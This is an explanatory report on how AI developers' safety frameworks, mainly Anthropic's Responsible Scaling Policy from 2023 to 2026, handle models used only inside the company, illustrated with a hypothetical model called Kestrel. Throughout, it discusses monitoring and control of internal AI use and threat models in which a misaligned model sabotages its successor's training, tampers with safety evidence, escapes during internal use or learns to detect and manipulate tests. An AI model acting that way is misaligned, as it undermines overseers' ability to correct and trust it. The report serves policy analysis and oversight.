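# How AI developers' published safety frameworks treat internal use of their models

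## What is a frontier safety framework, and where does internal use come in?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first such document in September 2023, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own that December. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea.

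The frameworks deal with a short list of severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, groups them under weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour. Autonomous behaviour means models acting against their developers' intentions or rapidly improving AI. With weapons and cyberattacks, the usual worry is that an outsider will use the model to do harm, so release is the natural time to act.

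Developers, however, use their models in their own work before they release them. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff or systems use a model for practical work, as distinct from training or testing it. In external deployment, the developer makes the model available to people or organisations outside the company. How far a developer's published promises bind it during internal deployment depends on the wording of its framework, and sometimes on a single verb that the framework does not define.

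### The if-then structure

A framework is essentially a set of promises that the developer will take certain measures if a model can do certain things. The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to large-scale harm. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

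The developer then tests the model, trying to draw out its full ability so as not to underestimate it, and compares the results with the threshold. The developer's formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold is called the capability determination. If it has, the developer applies safeguards, which are of two broad kinds. Weight security protects the model's trained parameters from theft, because anyone who has them can run the model. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with the model, or what the model itself can do in use.

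The developer must then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats this judgement as a separate threshold. Crossing a capability threshold shows that a model could enable extreme harm, while a second test determines whether the developer may release the model or train it further with the safeguards in place. If the developer may not, a halt clause requires development or use to stop until specified safeguards exist. The Forum believes this conditional design lets companies prepare for risks that have not yet appeared, without building safeguards too early or too late.

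Not every framework has all these parts. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve and weight security in eleven, but conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. METR counted an element as present whether the promise was vague or strict. Anthropic has since loosened the structure. In February 2026 it separated the safeguards it recommends to the whole industry from those it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do.

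### The Seoul commitments and the main versions

Most companies with a framework published it because they had promised to. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents, includes frameworks from twelve of the twenty. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had none when the list was compiled. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

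The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Some of the commitments apply before release. The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders, and to assess risks throughout a model's life. But they have to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", so each company can decide how early to start.

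In the table, "by December 2025" marks documents that came out before METR listed them that month. For Anthropic's versions, the table gives the effective dates stated in Anthropic (2026) and the changelog of the company's current policy.

| Date | Developer or signatories | Document |
|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) |
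| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) |
| October 15, 2024 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.0 |
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.1 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Version 2 |
| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 |
| By December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
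| By December 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| By December 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework |
| By December 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework |
| By December 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| By December 2025 | Magic | AGI Readiness Policy |
| By December 2025 | Naver | AI Safety Framework |
| By December 2025 | G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| By December 2025 | Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
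| By December 2025 | NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 |
| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 |
| April 29, 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 |
| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |

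Legal requirements have driven some of the recent work on frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. OpenAI (2026) issued its Frontier Governance Framework to address such duties, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links a round of fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising the Preparedness Framework.

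### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer begins to train a model, Kestrel, in January. A framework could require the developer to forecast Kestrel's capabilities before training starts, or to test unfinished versions periodically during training. Securing the model's weights matters from the start of training, since a thief can copy them as soon as they exist.

After training ends in April, a test team examines Kestrel in an isolated computing environment. The developer may now have to run a full set of evaluations, make a capability determination, and contain the model. After its July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now describes training without live internet access as the responsible approach.

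In May, thirty researchers start using Kestrel for their daily work. This is the start of internal deployment, before anyone outside the company has seen the model, and a framework could require a safety review first. In June, every engineer gets access. Copies of Kestrel run for hours with little supervision, writing code, running experiments and preparing data to train the next model. Suitable requirements for this stage are limits on what the model can access, monitoring of what it does, and perhaps a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. In September, the company releases Kestrel to the public with deployment safeguards built for outside users.

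By then the model has done four months of work inside the company. If only release triggers the safeguards, the framework required none of them during those months, and it never will if the developer keeps Kestrel for itself. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep a growing number of advanced systems internal for this kind of work, some of them for as long as they are in use. They reason that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, and that a company that automates their work gains a lead it may prefer not to share. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that outsiders know little about current internal use.

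A model carries risks even when only its developer uses it. Employees can misuse it, often through internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product, and thieves can steal it. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, could also tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names all of these dangers.

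The boundary between testing and internal deployment is less clear than it appears in Kestrel's calendar. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. But its research stage includes using models in isolated environments as well as training and testing them, so a researcher can use a model for real work before it formally enters internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment more broadly, as any step that makes a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Under that definition, use by Kestrel's test team in April might already count.

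### Four ways to treat internal use

A developer can write an explicit clause that names internal use and sets a condition for it. OpenAI, for example, requires a review before employees use a model for practical work, although it announced this requirement in a post on its website rather than in the Preparedness Framework.

A requirement that applies during development can cover internal use without mentioning it. METR quotes OpenAI's rule that models with the most dangerous capabilities need safeguards while still under development, "irrespective of deployment plans". Unreleased models that staff use are normally still under development, so the rule covers that use in practice. It is less clear that the rule covers a finished model that the company never releases, because someone could argue that such a model is neither under development nor deployed.

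Some duties only require the developer to report. Anthropic, for example, commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. This gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack, and the prospect of publication may make managers more careful. But the duty does not itself restrict internal use, which can begin before the analysis is published.

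A framework may also leave out internal use entirely. The company may still have rules for its staff in unpublished documents, but nobody outside can hold it to them. A single framework can combine these treatments, for example by including an explicit clause for a model that automates research but nothing about a model that could help an employee build a weapon.

### What "deployment" leaves open

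A company might promise, "We will not deploy a model above the threshold until its safeguards are in place." Its model Kestrel crosses the threshold in April, thirty researchers start working with it in May, and the safeguards are ready in September. The company has broken its promise if "deploy" means putting a model to use, but kept it if "deploy" means releasing a model to customers. Both meanings are common. Software engineers routinely deploy tools to their own colleagues, and AI companies also use "deployment" to mean a launch.

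The UK and Republic of Korea governments defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" in the text of the Seoul commitments, but not "deploy", which occurs throughout it. This gap matters most where a company has promised to halt deployment but not development. In METR's comparison, Amazon, Naver and xAI were in that position in late 2025, so whether their halt clauses covered use by their own staff depended on the meaning of "deploy".

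Stix and colleagues give some support to the wide reading of "deploy", which includes internal use. They examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be interpreted more broadly than public or commercial release. Some of the definitions cover internal use outright. This finding applies only partly to company frameworks, because it concerns what a statutory term could mean, and a developer that wrote its own document may have meant something narrower. The surrounding text often helps clarify the meaning. In a clause that requires filters against malicious customers, "deploy" probably means release, but if a framework elsewhere specifies "external deployment", that suggests "deployment" alone covers both internal and external use.

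A safety framework is a voluntary policy, so when its wording doesn't settle a question, the developer usually decides the answer, rather than a court. Anthropic assigns such judgement calls to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' documents, found commitments vague enough that readers struggle to determine whether a company has kept them.

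### Six points for reading a clause

To compare clauses from different developers, a reader needs the same six facts about each.

1. What triggers it: a test result, a formal determination, or the start of a certain kind of use. If the trigger is a determination and the developer makes none until June, Kestrel's work in May falls outside the clause.
2. Which uses it covers. Some clauses might apply to any use by staff, others only to use on a large scale or to AI systems that do research on their own.
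3. What it requires. Publishing an analysis is a much lighter duty than restricting access, and restricting access is lighter than stopping.
4. By when the developer must act, whether before the first employee logs in or some weeks afterwards.
5. Who decides that the condition is met. It may be the executives who want to use the model, a board, or a reviewer from outside the company.
6. What exceptions it allows, for instance for safety research or in response to what competitors do.

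A strict requirement can have little effect if another part of the rule is weak. For example, a rule that requires a safety case before "large-scale" internal use would not apply to Kestrel's thirty researchers in May, and whether it applied in June would depend on who decides what counts as large.

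## What did Anthropic's policy require of internal use from 2023 to 2025?

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to log and monitor all internal use of a sufficiently dangerous model. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced these specific measures with a general test that it could meet in different ways. It also announced a new duty to argue in writing that it had controlled the risk of misalignment in any model able to automate AI research, and it made this duty a commitment in version 2.1.

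The rules depended on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards numbered by strictness. ASL-2 was the baseline, and the specific rules on internal use began at ASL-3. Anthropic first deployed a model under ASL-3 in May 2025. By then it had already dropped the detailed rules of version 1.0, which no model had triggered.

### Version 1.0: logs of all internal use

In version 1.0, a model fell under ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic divided the safeguards into containment measures, for possessing such a model, and deployment measures, for using it. It headed the deployment measures "Required for internal/external use" and applied them to outputs that the model produced "externally or internally". This leaves little doubt that "deploy" includes use by staff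 in this version.

One deployment measure, "Internal usage controls", dealt with staff directly. It covered "all internal use", including training, other research, and red-teaming, in which experts test whether they can make a model do harm. Anthropic would run its automated misuse detection on internal use as well as customers' use. It would also record the model's inputs and outputs, keep the records for at least 30 days, and monitor them for abnormal activity.

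The monitoring had to cover both harmful use by people and "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Anthropic thus treated the model itself as a possible source of harm, and it listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the risks of possessing powerful AI. If Kestrel, the imaginary model in the earlier timeline, had met the ASL-3 definition, Anthropic would have had to log the thirty researchers' work in May and the long unsupervised runs in June.

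The rule was less clear about what had to happen before internal use began. Read literally, it applied every ASL-3 deployment measure to internal outputs, including a requirement that world-class experts red-team the model and fail to get dangerous help from it. But red-teaming is an internal use, so nobody could have run the test without breaking the rule. Anthropic presumably meant to require only the internal controls for staff use.

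### Version 2.0: access controls instead of red-teaming

In October 2024 Anthropic began to attach safeguards to particular capabilities instead of whole classes of model. It set one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another for automating AI research. Only the weapons threshold required the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which set rules on use. Self-replication became a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require ASL-3. As a result, a model with worrying autonomy but no dangerous knowledge of weapons no longer triggered any ASL-3 rule on how staff used it.

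To meet the Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. The standard listed seven criteria. The red-teaming criterion applied only to "generally accessible systems". Another, "Trusted users", allowed Anthropic to share a version of the model with reduced safeguards if it first set criteria for when this was appropriate and showed that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". These controls could include vetting users, restricting access, monitoring, keeping logs and preparing for incidents.

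The criterion does not mention employees. Anthropic spelled out the distinction only in the changelog at the end of the document, where it wrote that general-access systems would still have to pass intensive red-teaming, while "internal use, safety testing and deployments to sufficiently trusted users" would instead require access controls and monitoring.

This split has practical grounds. Red-teaming a public product shows whether strangers can get past its safeguards, whereas a company knows who its employees are and can withdraw their access. Some employees also need a model without safeguards. Under version 2.0, for example, Anthropic's testers were to use models without safety training, because that training can hide what a model can do.

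The table applies the six reading points to both clauses.

| Point | Version 1.0: internal usage controls | Version 2.0: trusted users |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model meets the ASL-3 definition | Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the weapons threshold |
| Uses covered | All internal use, including research and training | Sharing a version with reduced safeguards; the changelog adds internal use and safety testing |
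| Requirement | Automated detection, 30-day logs, monitoring | Criteria for trusted access, and controls that give equivalent assurance |
| Deadline | Before deployment | Before deployment, though interim measures can stand in |
| Who decides | Nobody named for this clause | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Exceptions | Loosening in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state | Lower safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones |

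Version 2.0 was clearer about who decides. If the two officials decided to go ahead, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic also promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic had documented its controls on staff without judging whether those controls were good enough.

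### What the trusted-user clause left undefined

Anthropic did not say whether employees automatically count as trusted users. Its changelog lists "internal use" separately from "sufficiently trusted users", which suggests that staff did not have to qualify as trusted. On that reading, every engineer could have used a version of Kestrel with reduced safeguards in June, provided Anthropic controlled and monitored access. If staff did have to qualify, Anthropic would have needed criteria to choose among them.

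The standard of "equivalent" assurance is also hard to apply. A public system passed if realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. An employee may have much greater access than any customer, and Anthropic did not explain what level of control would make up for that. It set no minimum period for keeping logs, and it introduced its list of controls with "could include", so none of them was compulsory.

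A more serious gap concerns models that act without close supervision. The Deployment Standard dealt with people who misuse a model and had no equivalent of the earlier requirement to watch for unexpected actions by the model itself. Anthropic mentioned the danger of an AI system subverting its operators' goals only as an example of a future risk that might lead it to refine the policy. Vetting Kestrel's engineers would do little about what its copies did during hours of unsupervised work. Monitoring might catch a problem, but only if Anthropic designed it to look for misbehaviour by the model as well as by the user.

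Anthropic left the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive to resolve unintended ambiguities, and aimed to clarify the wording in the next update. Seven months later, Anthropic repeated the trusted-user criterion word for word in version 2.2.

### Why Anthropic loosened the detail

Anthropic wanted its ASL-3 requirements to be less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes. It argued that stating the standard to be met, rather than the measures for meeting it, would let it adapt its safeguards as its understanding of risks improved. It had already found that particular testing methods could become outdated as research progressed. For the trusted-user tier, it argued more narrowly that safeguards should be able to vary with the setting in which people use a model.

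The case for flexibility is strong for technical defences, which change quickly, but weaker for the 30-day logs. The logging rule did not require any particular technology, and Anthropic could have kept it as a minimum alongside the new test.

Critics have objected to the loss of detail in general. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes commitments that are too vague to check, and that criticism applies to "equivalent levels of assurance". An auditor can check whether a company kept its logs for 30 days, but has no agreed way to measure equivalence. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked why Anthropic published so little about how staff could report breaches, and could think of no harm in publishing more, except that the details might look weak.

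Neither objection concerned the internal-use clause, where secrecy is easier to defend than the commenter allowed. A full description of how Anthropic monitors its staff could help a malicious employee avoid detection. But Anthropic could still have published a minimum, as it did in 2023.

### The affirmative case about misalignment

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic took another approach, the affirmative case, in which the developer has to argue that a model is safe and a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic had said that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today", but that it expected higher safety levels might require it.

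A year later, in version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals once a model reached the research-automation threshold. The case would have to come with accountability for both its reasoning and its implementation. The requirement was not yet in force, and Anthropic planned to settle the details once its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

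In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two and turned the forecast into a commitment for the lower one. That threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. For a model at that level, Anthropic said it "will develop" a case that identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. The case would cover, as relevant, the model's capabilities, its alignment, safeguards such as monitoring, and Anthropic's overall reasoning. The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and there Anthropic still only expected to require such a case. Version 2.2 kept this wording.

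The wording did not require Anthropic to prove that a model was aligned. Anthropic could admit that it was unsure of a model's aims and still argue that its monitoring would catch any sabotage in time, or that the model was not capable enough to do serious damage unnoticed.

The duty covered internal use because it depended on what a model could do, whether or not Anthropic released it. When Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to stop, in version 2.2, it explained in the changelog that the danger at AI R&D-4 came from "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" and generally did not depend on theft. A case that ignored internal use would therefore have missed the main danger. If Kestrel could do a junior researcher's whole job in April, Anthropic would have had to explain what stopped the model from corrupting its successor's training data in June,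 even if the company never sold access to it.

But the duty did not require Anthropic to adopt any particular control. Anthropic did not require the ASL-3 Deployment Standard at the AI R&D-4 threshold, so the trusted-user criterion did not apply there. The policy mentioned monitoring only as an example of what the case might describe.

The policy was also unclear about when the affirmative case was due. It listed the case among the required safeguards and allowed Anthropic to deploy or store a model above a threshold only with those safeguards in place. This implies that the case had to be ready before staff used the model. However, the procedures for assessing safeguards explained how to judge the deployment and security standards but not what made an affirmative case adequate, so thirty researchers could have been using Kestrel while managers debated whether a draft was enough.

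### Disclosure about models that stay inside the company

In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model. If it did not deploy a model publicly but trained it further or deployed it in a limited way, it would "likely instead share evaluation details with a relevant U.S. Government entity", according to a footnote that was still in version 2.2.

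Anthropic made a firmer promise to notify such a body if a model required stronger protections than ASL-2. This promise did not depend on release, so it covered models used only by staff. Employees would also see summaries of the reports, with highly sensitive information removed. The public had no comparable assurance, so Anthropic could have used a model internally for months without publishing anything about its test results.

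### The first use of ASL-3, in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule that out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company met each criterion of the Deployment Standard, mostly by making it harder for outside users to extract help with weapons.

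To show that it met the trusted-user criterion, Anthropic pointed to a system of exemptions for organisations with legitimate reasons to work on sensitive science. Anthropic had to have an established relationship with each organisation, and it checked that the organisation was genuine, took basic security measures and had a record of following the usage policy. Organisations that qualified were exempt from some of the automated blocking but were still monitored. Anthropic did not explain how its own employees fitted into this system. It referred readers to a separate Deployment Safeguards Report for a fuller argument that its measures were sufficient.

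According to the account of weight security, employees who needed access to the model's weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expired automatically. These controls make theft harder but have little effect on ordinary use, since a researcher can have a model write code or run experiments without handling its weights.

Anthropic did mention one internal use, which was having Claude help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, as part of stricter controls on the code repositories that held model weights and security infrastructure. Such work could give a misaligned model an opportunity for sabotage, but neither of the policy's main rules on internal use clearly applied to it. The trusted-user criterion addressed misuse by people, and Anthropic had to make an affirmative case only for a model that could do an entry-level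 researcher's whole job.

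## What does Anthropic's 2026 policy require of models used only inside the company?

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required the company to publish a risk analysis of its riskiest internal models, including any it never releases. The policy no longer requires particular safeguards before staff can use a model, except in a few scenarios that depend on competitors.

### From required safeguards to published analysis

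Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no such general prohibition. It requires Anthropic to assess the risk, publish its assessment in a Risk Report every three to six months, and explain whether the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic can proceed even if it judges a risk to be significant, provided it says so and gives its reasons.

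As in 2024, Anthropic wanted its policy to be less prescriptive. The policy now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about its systems, and uses the term "AI Safety Level" only as a label for Anthropic's existing safeguards.

Anthropic had already tried the new approach in a pilot report on the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4, published with a review by METR (Anthropic, 2025). On February 10, 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the threshold that would have required the company to make an affirmative case about misalignment. But it added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a sabotage report on the model anyway.

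Two weeks later, Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 when it rewrote the policy. It still thinks a developer should make a strong argument that its AI systems will not commit sabotage, but it now includes this only in its recommendations to the industry.

### Which internal models a Risk Report must cover

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each Risk Report has a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model that is publicly deployed on that date. It must also cover an internally deployed model if, by the time of publication, Anthropic has determined that two things are true:

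1. The model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or from automated research and development. High-stakes misalignment means that a heavily used system with access to sensitive assets could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Automated R&D means that AI could dramatically speed up research, which Anthropic currently judges by AI research alone.
2. Those risks significantly exceed the risks of the models in an earlier Risk Report.

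At a minimum, Anthropic must treat any internal model that it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" as meeting this test.

Suppose Anthropic had built Kestrel, staff had used it since May, and the company published a Risk Report in August with a coverage date in mid-July. If Anthropic has determined that Kestrel is significantly riskier than the models in its last report, it must include Kestrel. If it sees only a modest increase in risk, it can leave Kestrel out until the next report, which will cover the model because of its public release in September. The automatic rule might not require Anthropic to include Kestrel sooner. Copies of Kestrel work for hours with little supervision, but engineers still choose the tasks, and the policy does not define "large-scale" or "fully autonomous".

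The comparison with earlier reports gives some protection against gradual increases in risk. If Anthropic builds a series of internal models, each slightly riskier than the last, it must compare the newest with models that a Risk Report has covered, so the small differences add up until they count as significant.

Version 3.0 had a broader rule that covered internal models that could pose significant risks "above and beyond those posed by our public models". Those risks included help with chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, the test for internal models no longer included the weapons risks. The changelog does not explicitly describe this narrowing. The closest entry, for version 3.3, mentions only refinements to Anthropic's updates on individual models.

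Anthropic no longer has to analyse an internal model that is exceptional only in its weapons capabilities. It might defend this change with an argument it made in 2025, that the weapons danger comes mainly from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, since only a few vetted researchers would use an internal one. But a single malicious employee with an unfiltered model could still do harm.

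### What Anthropic must explain about its internal models

For each model in scope, Anthropic must describe the evidence about its capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place, and the risk that remains. As before, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its competitors already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

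A Risk Report can also restrict what Anthropic does afterwards. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard, it must either keep to that description or record and report noteworthy changes. For example, if it had described how it monitored engineers' use of Kestrel and then stopped monitoring, it would have to disclose this in the next report. It also "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

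Staff may start using a model between reports, so the policy also requires a retrospective review. In the next report, Anthropic must discuss how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable given new information. This requirement applies only to models that meet the scope test.

In the August report, Anthropic would have to explain why it let thirty researchers use Kestrel in May. The review could not undo any sabotage that had already happened, but managers would know in advance that they would have to defend their decision publicly. The review's main weakness is that Anthropic reviews its own decisions.

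### The two columns of safeguards

Anthropic uses a table to set out its own plans beside its recommendations to the whole industry. Two of the table's thresholds directly concern internal use.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Describe the systems' capabilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, probably with the help of code review, restricted access and internal monitoring |
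| Automated R&D | Keep centralised logs of all critical AI development and analyse them with AI; assess models' alignment systematically; pursue ambitious security research; publish Risk Reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the most access could not get significant help towards a catastrophe, probably with the help of an internal Usage Policy and controls on staff |

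The recommended controls would limit the ability of employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the internal Usage Policy. A developer would have to account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than its products, and for insiders who modify a model without permission.

Anthropic does not commit to any of these recommendations. It calls them the "north star" for its planning but says it cannot promise to follow them unilaterally.

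The column of Anthropic's own plans is harder to interpret because most entries begin with "We will", whether or not the commitment is firm. According to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so each one is only as firm as its source. The promise to describe internal monitoring comes from the rules on Risk Reports, which are as binding as a voluntary policy can be, while the promise of centralised logs comes from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic explicitly says are not hard commitments.

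In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also objected that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep risks low, so if it does less, its own safeguards must be inadequate. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation on misalignment continuously, but declines to guarantee this because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

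The table's recommendations on weapons also leave a gap. They cover people who use a developer's products or steal its models, but not employees who use an unfiltered internal version. The table covers malicious employees only at the automated R&D threshold, so a model could be dangerous in an insider's hands well before any recommendation about insiders applied.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

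The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals on which Anthropic reports its progress. The most important goal for internal use is called "eyes on everything". Anthropic would gather logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, concerning behaviour by people or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for its models.

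If Anthropic achieved this, it would have a record of Kestrel writing code and preparing its successor's training data in June. The plan goes further than the 2023 logging rule, but it is a goal, whereas the rule was a requirement.

Anthropic shares the Roadmap with its full-time employees, the board and the Trust, and publishes a redacted version. It can change the goals, though it says it will try to avoid making them easier simply because it has failed to meet them. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic said falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company, so the pressure to meet the goals is mostly reputational.

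Anthropic has reported meeting some of its goals. By April it had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, nearly three months early, it met its goal of building an automated system for finding ways past the filters against biological and chemical weapons. None of this work restricts what staff may do with a model.

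### What the Risk Reports have disclosed

Anthropic published the first report under the new policy, its *Risk Report* (2026), in February. Between the first and second reports, it also published the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, is the clearest example of what the scope rule can reveal, because it disclosed two unreleased models. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 1 resembled the company's Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even internally. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and for internal use only. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

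Anthropic could have disclosed nothing about Model 2 under the previous policy. The current scope rule probably required Anthropic to include the model in a report, because the comparison was with the considerably weaker models in the February report.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop serious harm. It considered customers' use of its models less likely than its own to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its models were already doing much of its work, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes the statement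 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems.

The August report described a review before internal deployment and included an appendix on monitoring internal use. The policy does not specify either measure. It assigns approval of "relevant" deployment decisions to the Responsible Scaling Officer and lets the company choose its controls.

Anthropic also disclosed failures. One involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. In another, the filters against biological weapons were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic had not noticed the gap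 earlier and revised its February rating for the worse. The scale of the lapse weakens the argument that weapons risks matter only after a public release.

These admissions support the case for Risk Reports, since outsiders might not otherwise have learned of the failures. But they also show that a report can be wrong for months when the company does not know how its own safeguards are working. thezvi questioned Anthropic's confidence that monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, pointing to tests in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic examined those tests only after events at OpenAI prompted a wider review. The tests were evaluations rather than ordinary staff use, so they are indirect evidence about internal monitoring.

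Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The policy had not required full monitoring coverage, and it does not require Anthropic to maintain the new level, though Anthropic must report noteworthy changes to the monitoring once a Risk Report has described it.

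### When outsiders review the reports

Anthropic says it will work towards regular external review, but it requires one only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold and the report's public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model could therefore do a great deal of internal research without triggering a mandatory review.

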